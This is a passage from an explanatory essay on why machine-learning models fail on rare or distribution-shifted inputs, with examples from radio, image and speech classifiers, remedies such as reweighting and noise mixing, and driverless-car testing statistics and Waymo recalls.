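| 10 dB | 92.7–98.7% | 59.3–70.1% |
| 15 dB | 98.2–99.1% | 80.6–80.7% |
| 20 dB | 98.0–99.8% | 94.1–98.4% |
| Average | 95.9–97.8% | 68.7–71.2% |

At 5 dB, the wanted signal had about three times the power of the interference, and leaving interference out of training lowered accuracy by 50 to 58 percentage points. The recordings still contained enough information to identify the signals, because the classifier trained with interference identified more than 90% of them. Several of the lower accuracy figures are close to 40%, 60% or 80%. If the five types of signal were equally common, this suggests that the classifier trained without interference stopped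 recognizing whole types one after another as the interference grew.

A test without interference would not have revealed the failure. With the same kind of radio at the same noise level, a classifier trained and tested on interference-free signals was 100.0% accurate.

A shift towards easier inputs can also reduce accuracy. When de Vrieze and colleagues trained a classifier only on signals at 10 dB, its accuracy at 20 dB was 57.2%, although the 20 dB signals had a tenth as much noise relative to their power. Results varied by about ten points between repetitions, but a classifier trained on every noise level classified practically all of the 20 dB signals correctly.

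They attribute these failures to the classifier's features, twelve hand-designed measurements such as how much the signal's amplitude varies. Noise increases that variation, so a boundary that separates two modulations at one noise level is in the wrong place at another. A feature with a built-in correction for noise stayed constant across noise levels, but interference disrupted the correction because the receiver could not separate the interfering signal's power from the wanted signal's.

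The classifier was a simple linear one, whereas modern neural networks learn their own features. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) tested neural networks, and its results also support the explanation. The networks had to recognise individual transmitters by small imperfections in their hardware. When the pattern of echoes changed between training and testing, two networks lost more than 45% in accuracy. A third, which received the signal's frequency spectrum, lost 5% to 8%, and the accuracy of the paper's own design varied by no more than 1.6%. The networks differed only in how they represented the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio was 30 dB, so noise did not cause the losses. Changing the statistics of how the signal fades hardly affected any of the networks.

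The problem also occurs outside such experiments, in classifiers of satellite-navigation interference. In *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (2025), a network reached 99.9% accuracy on recordings from real highways after training on similar data. Accuracy fell sharply when the training and test data came from different collections, and training on indoor recordings was useless for classifying the highway recordings. A network trained on all the collections together reached about 91%.

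*Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A classifier trained in one test area was 99.58% accurate there and 21.86% accurate in a second area. This comparison is less controlled because the test changed instead of the training data. The surroundings and receiving conditions also differed, and the second area had several types of interference that the first lacked. If the classifier had no label for those types, it could not have identified them correctly.

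### Training on one noise and meeting another

Training with interference helped because the test had the same kind of interference. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) asked whether training on one kind of noise also helps with another. They used two kinds that look much alike to people: salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel.

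They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog and chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on different versions of the photographs. Networks trained on one distortion consistently beat people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa.

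More variety in training did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight versions of the images, which included blur, rotation, low contrast and one of the two noises. These networks did well on everything they had trained on, but were only 11% to 14% accurate on the noise left out of training. A network trained on that noise exceeded 70%, so at least 56 percentage points of the error were avoidable.

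Those networks are now old, and they were trained from scratch. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) started with a vision transformer, a newer design, that could already recognise ImageNet photographs, and trained copies of it further on 10,000 blurred or noisy images. Training on blur made little or no difference to accuracy on noise, and vice versa, so the extra training did no harm but still helped only with the distortion it used.

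Training with varied noise has worked better in speech recognition. *SimClass* (2025) trained classroom speech recognisers on the same speech with different background sounds and compared them on the same two test sets. A recogniser trained with every kind of noise in a sound library, including cars and traffic, did notably better than one trained only with adult babble, and as well as one trained with simulated classroom noise. Variety may have helped here because all these sounds are added to a voice. Most of the other distortions that Geirhos and colleagues used had little in common with the noise left out of training, which may be why variety did not help there.

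The full library also contained more recordings than the babble alone, which could explain part of the benefit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models* (2025) describes a more tightly controlled design. For each clean command, the researchers randomly selected a segment of environmental noise, a segment of impulsive noise (short, sudden sounds) and a signal-to-noise ratio between −5 and 25 dB. They used the same selections in three training sets, one with environmental noise, one with impulsive noise and one with both. Any difference between the resulting models therefore comes from the type of noise, not from its loudness or the choice of commands.

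### Whether web-scale training removes the problem

Nobody can train a model on every distortion individually, but a collection of hundreds of millions of web images already contains many of them. CLIP models, which learn from such collections, are far better at recognising sketches than models trained on ImageNet's photographs. This may be because they learned to generalise from photographs to sketches, or because their training data included sketches.

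#### Removing near-copies

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first looked for copies of the test images. LAION-400M, a collection of images from the web, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a standard sketch test, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close match in LAION-400M to 69% on those with a duplicate.

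They then took about 200 million images and, for each test sketch, removed every image that resembled it more than any ImageNet training image did. This removed 8.3 million images, and they trained a new CLIP model on the rest. Its accuracy on sketches was 44.8%, compared with 50.2% before the removal. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to reach about 14%. The closest matches therefore explained about five points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

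#### Removing a whole style

The 2023 paper acknowledged that the pruned collection still contained many sketches of other things. Several of the same researchers reached a different conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and found that the pruned collection still held at least 11 million renditions.

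They used the classifiers to build a collection of 57 million images that was almost entirely photographs. They then trained CLIP models of the same design on this collection and on others of equal size, and tested them on images from which they had removed the wrong style:

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
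| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. With 4 million to 57 million training images, a model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as a model trained on random web images. Adding photographs therefore did not close the gap, at least at these sizes. But models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

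The two sets of measurements are compatible, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present theirs as a direct challenge to the 2023 paper. A CLIP model trained on sketches of many things can recognise a sketch unlike any of them, but one trained almost only on photographs recognises far fewer sketches.

#### What variety adds

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested the cases in between. They kept the test sketches fixed, kept the training sets similar in size, and varied which styles and objects the sets contained:

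| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other objects among the possible answers | 19.2% |
| Photographs, and sketches of objects not among the possible answers | 27.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of objects not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
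| As many styles, with sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on other styles, such as paintings and clip art, closed about two-fifths of the gap between the first row and the last. Varied training data can therefore partly make up for a missing kind of input, but not for every style. Accuracy on very simple doodles stayed poor however varied the training was, and Kempf and colleagues found that the model shared few internal features between doodles and other images.

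The second row shows a risk of partial coverage. Training on sketches of some of the possible answers did not help the model recognize sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut by assuming that any sketch must show one of the objects it had seen sketched. Training on sketches of objects outside the list of answers did help, which supports this explanation. A developer who adds noise only to recordings of "stop" and "go" could create the same problem, because the model may learn that a noisy recording is always one of those two commands.

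#### Distortions that the web lacks

The change in training data has also made old tests less informative. ImageNet-C was for years the standard test of robustness to blur, noise and similar distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that it no longer measures performance on unfamiliar inputs, because web training sets are full of blurred and noisy pictures. They designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with unrelated image patches.

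The 58 vision models tested were much less accurate on these distortions than on ImageNet-C. Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most of the distortions, although people did better on some of the strongest ones. In 2018, people had been far ahead on unfamiliar distortions, so this result is evidence that the models' improvement does not come only from training on the test conditions. The models may be using cues that people ignore, such as the background, and they made different mistakes than people did.

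Web-scale training brings many former test conditions into the training set, so they are no longer a shift, and adds variety that helps somewhat with conditions that are still missing. The first effect may partly explain why moderate hiss no longer degrades speech recognition but heavily overlapping speech does, since transcribed conversation is still scarce.

### Errors that remain without any shift

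Rare cases can fail even when training, test and use have the same proportions. Both sums in the formula at the start of this section are then zero, but the recogniser still gets 40% of noisy recordings wrong. When Feldman and Zhang removed the memorised images from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the related test images fell by 27 points, even though the mix of test images had not changed.

Even an input of a kind the model has never seen does not prove that the distribution has shifted. In the earlier collection of 10,000 recordings, the estimated missing mass was 16%, so about 160 of every 1,000 new recordings from the same source should be of an unfamiliar kind. If a developer finds 165 such recordings among 1,000 from users, chance is enough to explain the difference, but if the developer finds 300, the distribution has almost certainly changed.

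Shift also can't explain errors at the information limit. Harper and colleagues' radio classifier had trained on signals at −20 dB and still could only guess at them. Shift doesn't explain errors on ambiguous inputs either, such as the junction where turning left and turning right are equally safe.

Some tests do not separate distribution shift from difficulty. *OODBench* (2026) reports that vision-language models did significantly worse on images outside the expected distribution than on ordinary ones. However, the researchers used existing models' scores to decide which images were outside it, so they may also have selected images that are blurred, cluttered or hard to label. A model could fail on such images even if they were common in training.

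### How to tell the causes apart

Suppose the recogniser's error is 2.4% in testing and 13.4% in use. A developer could find the causes in this order:

1. Take a random sample of recordings from users, transcribe them carefully, and sort them and the test recordings into the same kinds. Then compare the shares and errors of each kind. If the changed shares account for the whole rise, the mix is the cause. If the error on one kind has itself risen, divide that kind more finely and look for something new in it.

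2. Have two people transcribe the failed recordings independently. If they disagree with each other, the recording may be ambiguous or inaudible. If they agree with each other and the model but not with the reference transcript, the reference is probably wrong or follows different rules.

3. Count how many training examples there are of each kind that fails. If there are none, compare the total share of unfamiliar recordings in use with the estimated missing mass, as in the example with 160 and 300 recordings. A much larger share points to a gap in where or when the developer collected data.

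4. Train a second model with more examples of the failing kind, and test both models on the same held-out recordings. If the error falls, the recordings contained usable information and the first model had not learned to use it.

5. If some error remains, find out whether people can do the task from the same recordings. If they can, try a different model or a different representation of the input. If they can't, the cause is still open, because people may also fall short of the information limit.

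The first step requires enough examples of each rare kind. A random test set of 1,000 recordings, 1% of them noisy, contains about ten noisy recordings, and an error rate of 40% measured on ten independent recordings is uncertain by about plus or minus 30 points. With 400 noisy recordings, the uncertainty falls to about plus or minus five points, so the developer should collect extra noisy recordings and weight the results by the true share of noisy recordings.

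As a control in the fourth step, the second model should have the same total number of training examples and training steps as the first, as in the CLIP experiments where renditions replaced photographs. Otherwise, it might do better only because it trained for longer. In the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, simply doubling the length of training improved accuracy on noisy images.

Li and colleagues used a version of this step to show that their distortions had not destroyed the images. They trained one large model further on 336,000 distorted images, then tested it on other photographs with the same distortions:

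| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of smaller pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Shifted segments and colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlaid shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Unrelated image patches | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Accuracy rose by about 30 points on average, so at least that much of the error was avoidable. The remaining third of errors on images covered with patches could come from information the patches hide, or the model could still have more to learn. The gain also doesn't show that the model became more robust in general, because it had trained on the exact distortions in the test.

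In the speech example, the second model's error on noisy recordings was 15%. Suppose people get 8% of the same recordings wrong. The developer can then divide up the average error:

| Source of error | Points when 30% of recordings are noisy | Points when 1% are noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | 1.4 | 1.98 |
| Noisy recordings: removed by more noisy training data | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| Noisy recordings: remaining gap between the second model and people | 2.1 | 0.07 |
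| Noisy recordings: error rate of people | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| Total | 13.4 | 2.4 |

More noisy training data would remove over half of the error that users experience, but only about a tenth of the error on the original test.

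## What happens when rare cases are made less rare

When a model fails because it has seen too few examples of a rare case, retraining it with more of them can both reveal the cause and fix the failure. But collecting enough new examples is slow and sometimes impossible, so developers also give their existing rare examples more influence, make artificial ones, or search old recordings for ones they overlooked.

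### Making rare examples count for more

Under reweighting, a developer multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight:

weight = share of the example's kind in use ÷ share of that kind in training

If noisy recordings make up 1% of the training set and 30% of the recordings in use, each noisy recording gets a weight of 30% ÷ 1%, or 30. Each clean one gets 70% ÷ 99%, or about 0.71. The weighted average loss is then a fair estimate of the average loss in use.

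The estimate is fair but imprecise, because a few examples dominate it. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Of 10,000 training recordings, 100 are noisy, with a weight of 30 each, and 9,900 are clean, with a weight of about 0.71 each. The weights add up to 10,000. The squared weights add up to about 95,000, of which the noisy recordings contribute 90,000. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000² ÷ 95,000, or about 1,050, assuming that the loss varies equally among noisy and clean recordings. If the developer replaced 900 of the clean recordings with new noisy ones, the weights would be 3 for noisy recordings and 0.78 for clean ones, and the effective sample size would be about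 6,900.

Resampling changes how often training uses each example instead of how much the example counts. Oversampling to a 30% share means repeating each noisy recording about 42 times as often as each clean one. Undersampling to the same share would mean discarding all but 233 of the 9,900 clean recordings. Oversampling gives the same average update as reweighting, but it spreads the effect of the noisy recordings over more, smaller steps. With one example per step, reweighting takes a step 30 times the normal size about once in 100 steps, while oversampling takes a normal step on a noisy recording in 30 of every 100.

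Both methods help if training neglected the 100 noisy recordings because they added so little to the average loss. That was the problem in Kunstner and colleagues' experiments, where giving rare classes more weight improved SGD. Neither method adds information about noises missing from the 100 recordings, and a kind of input with no training examples has no finite weight.

Large weights also magnify labelling errors. If most examples labelled rare are really common, as in the earlier example of a rare class with 1% of labels wrong, large weights mostly train the model to classify common inputs as rare.

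### Correcting the scores for rare answers

When the rare thing is an answer, such as an unusual radio modulation, a developer can correct the model's scores after training. A classifier gives each possible answer y a score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest. Ordinary training pushes these scores towards the logarithm of each answer's probability. By Bayes' rule, and apart from a constant that is the same for every answer, this has two parts:

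score of y ≈ ln P(x|y) + ln π_y

P(x|y) measures how well the input x fits the answer y, and π_y is that answer's share of the training set. A rare answer has a small π_y and so starts with a handicap. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, remove it by subtraction:

adjusted score of y = score of y − τ ln π_y

With τ = 1 and accurate scores, choosing the answer with the highest adjusted score minimises the average error rate across answers, counting each answer equally. If the developer knows what share of cases each answer accounts for in use, adding the logarithm of that share to the answer's adjusted score gives the lowest average error for that mix.

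For the transmitter that sent +A only once in 100 times, a received value of 1.5s gave +A a probability of about 17%, which puts its score 1.6 below that of −A. Since ln 0.01 is −4.6 and ln 0.99 is −0.01, the correction raises the score of +A by 4.6 relative to that of −A. Its lead is then 3.0, which corresponds to the 95% probability found earlier for a transmitter that sends both values equally often.

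If +A is still rare in use, the adjusted classifier will catch more of the rare signals but also raise many false alarms, because the input is no clearer. The method also works only for rare outputs. Background noise is a condition of the recording, not an output of a speech recogniser, so it has no logit to adjust.

### When weights stop working

Reweighting training examples can have almost no lasting effect on a network that fits all of them. A weight sets how much a mistake on an example counts during training, and such a network ends up making no mistakes on those examples.

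Suppose a model separates two classes using one measurement. The nearest common example is at 2, the nearest rare example is at 6, and the model has to place a cut-off c between them. Its steepness, a, is the rate at which the score changes with distance from the cut-off. Once the model fits both examples well, the cut-off with the lowest weighted loss is approximately

c = 4 − ln(rare weight ÷ common weight) ÷ 2a

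Without weights, the cut-off is halfway between the examples, at 4. Weights of 30 and 0.71 move it towards the common example and leave more room for the rare class, but the shift shrinks as the steepness grows:

| Steepness a | Cut-off without weights | Cut-off with weights of 30 and 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.98 |

Training keeps increasing the steepness, because steeper scores lower the loss even on examples the model already classifies correctly. The cut-off therefore drifts back to where it would have been without weights. A fixed logit adjustment weakens in the same way.

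*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) shows this in deep networks. The weights affected the networks early in training, but the effect faded later. Penalising large parameters, which limits the steepness, restored some of the effect. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trained networks to minimise the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. This method also failed at first, because the networks fitted every group in the training set but still did badly on new examples from the rare groups. It worked much better with strong regularisation or when training stopped early.

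Those additions make the very end of the tail harder to learn, because strong regularisation keeps a network from memorising examples that are the only one of their kind. A setting that helps a rare group with hundreds of examples may therefore harm a group with only one.

This problem affects large language models less. They usually train on their text only once or a few times and don't fit all of it, so the weight a developer gives each source still matters.

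### Mixing noise into clean recordings

A developer with too few noisy recordings can make more. Sound waves add together, so the sum of a clean voice recording and a fan recording is close to what a microphone would have picked up from both at once. The transcript of the clean recording is still correct for the mixture. To get a chosen signal-to-noise ratio in the input, the developer multiplies the noise by

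gain = √(voice power ÷ (noise power × 10^(SNR/10)))

At a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB, the noise has ten times the power of the voice. A developer with 10,000 clean recordings and 1,000 noise clips can make 10 million different pairs and mix each pair at many levels. These mixtures vary far more than repeated copies of 100 noisy recordings do.

A developer can also mix two single-voice recordings to make an overlapping one. The developer then knows exactly who said what and when, information that the earnings-call transcripts lost.

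Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SB-RF*, used mixing to train a program that removes noise from speech. They took 1,000 hours of clean speech and added noise from two sound libraries during training, at signal-to-noise ratios between −10 and 15 dB. They then tested the program on 10,000 sentences at between −10 and 0 dB, with speakers and noise clips that it had not met in training:

| Measure (higher is better) | Noisy recordings | After noise removal |
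|---|---|---|
| PESQ, an estimate of how listeners would rate the sound | 1.12 | 2.56 |
| ESTOI, an estimate of intelligibility with a maximum of 1 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| SI-SDR, the power of the speech relative to all errors in the signal | −5.4 dB | 10.4 dB |

The last row shows an improvement of 15.8 dB, or a factor of about 38 in power. The program therefore worked well on new clips at noise levels it had trained on. Part of the rise in PESQ occurred because Lu and colleagues also trained the program to score well on PESQ itself. Without that part of the training, PESQ reached only 2.14, while the other two scores hardly changed.

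Every system in this test trained on mixtures, so the results do not show how much the mixing contributed. The radio experiment by de Vrieze and colleagues is better evidence of that because it compared training with and without interference. Lu and colleagues also did not measure word errors, and cleaner sound does not guarantee a better transcript. In one of their examples, a rival program added speech-like sounds absent from the original, which a recogniser could transcribe as words.

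Mixing covers the noises in the developer's library and, to some extent, noises like them. Training on one kind of noise may help little with a different kind. Geirhos and colleagues' image networks were close to chance on a kind of noise missing from their training. Adding two recordings together also misses some effects of noise. People speak louder and pronounce words differently in a noisy place, so a calm studio voice mixed with a loud fan differs from someone talking beside a real one. Very loud sound can overload a microphone, and then the recording is no longer a simple sum of the sounds. Two audiobook readers mixed at random don't interrupt or answer each other, as people in a meeting do.

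### Finding rare driving scenes

Driving companies search their archives for rare scenes. They cannot create these scenes by adding recordings together, because other road users react to what they see.

Even a mediocre search program saves a lot of work. Suppose an archive holds a billion clips, of which 1,000 show a certain rare scene. A program that finds 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other clips will return 800 real cases and about a million false ones. A person then has to check about 1,250 clips to find each real case, which takes about three and a half hours at ten seconds a clip. A random search would take about 2,800 hours. The 200 missed cases are probably the ones least like what the program has learned, so the hardest cases are likely to stay scarce.

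Mobileye's tool for this is Meteor, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present as an alternative to simply collecting more data. According to Mobileye's account in CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, Meteor starts from a failure in recorded driving, such as an object on the road that the system did not detect. It then generates a possible cause, for example that the system misses low, small objects that blend into the road surface. It writes queries based on that idea to search millions of hours of driving data for similar scenes. If the system fails on those too, Meteor selects some of them as training examples.

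Mobileye intends the tool for failures that recur, not for events so unusual they will hardly ever happen again. A single example is not enough to distinguish Feldman's atypical kinds from his outliers, but searching a much larger archive can separate them by showing whether the scene has happened before.

Adding mined scenes makes rare cases more common in the training data, and the developer may have to correct for that. If debris appears in one training clip in 100 but only one in a million in real driving, the model may start to brake for shadows. In a classifier that has "debris" as one of its answers, the developer can undo the change by lowering that answer's score by about ln 10,000, or 9.2.

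### Simulating scenes and reasoning about them

A search may find only a handful of real cases. Mobileye's second tool, Genario, rebuilds a failure as an artificial scene and, according to CBINEWS, can vary the light, weather, road layout and visibility, as well as the shape and position of an obstacle. The account doesn't include failure rates from before or after either tool was used, so it doesn't verify Mobileye's claim that they improve driving.

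Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, also relies on simulation. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying recorded traffic is insufficient because the recorded cars don't react if the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, for example by braking earlier. In a closed-loop simulation the other cars respond, so developers can see the consequences of the simulated car's choices and train it by trial and error. Waymo says this lets it discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them on the road. A second model, the Critic, searches simulated and real trips for bad driving.

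Waymo's description of the simulator doesn't compare cars trained with it to cars trained without it. Simulation can make a rare scene as common as a developer likes, but the developer first needs a source for the scene. Genario, for example, has to start from a failure. A simulator that invents its own scenes may still omit a combination that nobody has recorded, or make other drivers behave unrealistically.

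Reasoning models are intended to need fewer examples of rare cases. Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models write a short explanation of a scene before planning a path through it. This is meant to help them apply what they know from common scenes to rare ones, much as reasoning helps language models recall rare facts. In Nvidia's own tests, reported in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult scenes than a version that planned a path directly. Waymo uses vision-language models for a similar purpose, such as interpreting a police officer's hand signals at a collision.

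Waymo has also added a safeguard that depends less on rare examples. A separate AI-based system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block paths that violate them. These checks can cover scenes that nobody has recorded, as long as the car perceives the scene correctly and someone has written a rule that applies.

### Why testing needs as much data as training

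A developer who has applied one of these remedies still has to find out whether it worked. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is about e^(−pn), like the chance that a training set misses a rare kind, and it drops below 5% once pn exceeds 3. After n trials with no failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

failure rate ≤ about 3/n

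Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. About the same number of training examples is needed to be 95% sure of including a one-in-a-million case. If one failure occurs in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n.

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. American driving caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

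Testing one rare scene takes even longer, because only the miles that contain it count. According to its own published data, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows what that distance could reveal about a scene if the cars had handled it correctly every time:

| The scene occurs once in | Expected encounters | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
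|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 2,713 | 0.11% |
| 1 million miles | 271 | 1.1% |
| 10 million miles | 27 | 11% |
| 100 million miles | 2.7 | No useful limit |

Real driving supports weaker conclusions than these. The trials aren't independent when several cars meet the same closed lane on the same night. The software also changes, so miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

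### A good average and several recalls

Waymo reports that its cars averaged 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%, but this figure depends on very few events. It works out to about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. That count could also rise, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report.

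Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports required by the regulator and methods from peer-reviewed papers, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The human figure excludes freeways and includes an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's cities get almost no snow, so the comparison includes almost no driving in it.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general result with older and less extensive data. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, although their rate in Austin was higher than the human one. Waymo's data to June 2026 show 84% fewer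 injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different period and type of crash.

#### The flooded road

During the same period, Waymo recalled its cars because they handled some rare situations badly. US law requires a company that recalls vehicles to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the reports on these recalls are Waymo's own account.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

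More pictures of floods might not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the water but did not respond correctly. On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, so that they would be less likely to meet a flooded, faster road. This first remedy did not change how the cars responded to such a road, so in the formula for the average error, it lowers the share of these scenes but not the error on them. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

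#### The construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. It lists 13 entries into construction zones:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | The car drove past ramp closure signs |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The cars drove past ramp closure signs |
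| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | The cars drove between cones into closed lanes |

After the April entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures, but the May entries still followed. According to the report, the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began to install new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

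These failures barely affect the average crash rate. The report mentions no collisions, so the 13 entries may have added nothing to the crash figures. Even if each had injured someone, the injury-crash rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The 82% figure is compatible with the recalls because it describes the risk over all the miles the cars drive, while the risk to a road worker depends on how the cars behave in construction zones.

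#### Failures after the fixes

The problem continued after the software update. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. The department said the cars had again driven into active construction zones, despite the corrective actions Waymo took after similar incidents in May.

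Waymo filed another recall report that month. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that relies on the car site Carscoops. Three of these entries came after Waymo imposed new limits on 6 November. The company says none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

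The number of entries hardly changed, with 13 in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. The update may still have helped, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Determining whether the failure rate fell would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars met and avoided in each period.

Two other recalls involved cars that recognised a rare situation but responded wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but drove on while the lights were still flashing. Most of the violations the regulator is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed its fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

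The other recall followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong, the car recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. A training set with thousands of clear pictures of officers signalling "stop" could still lack this case. The car also needed examples, or a rule, for what to do when its view of the officer was blocked.
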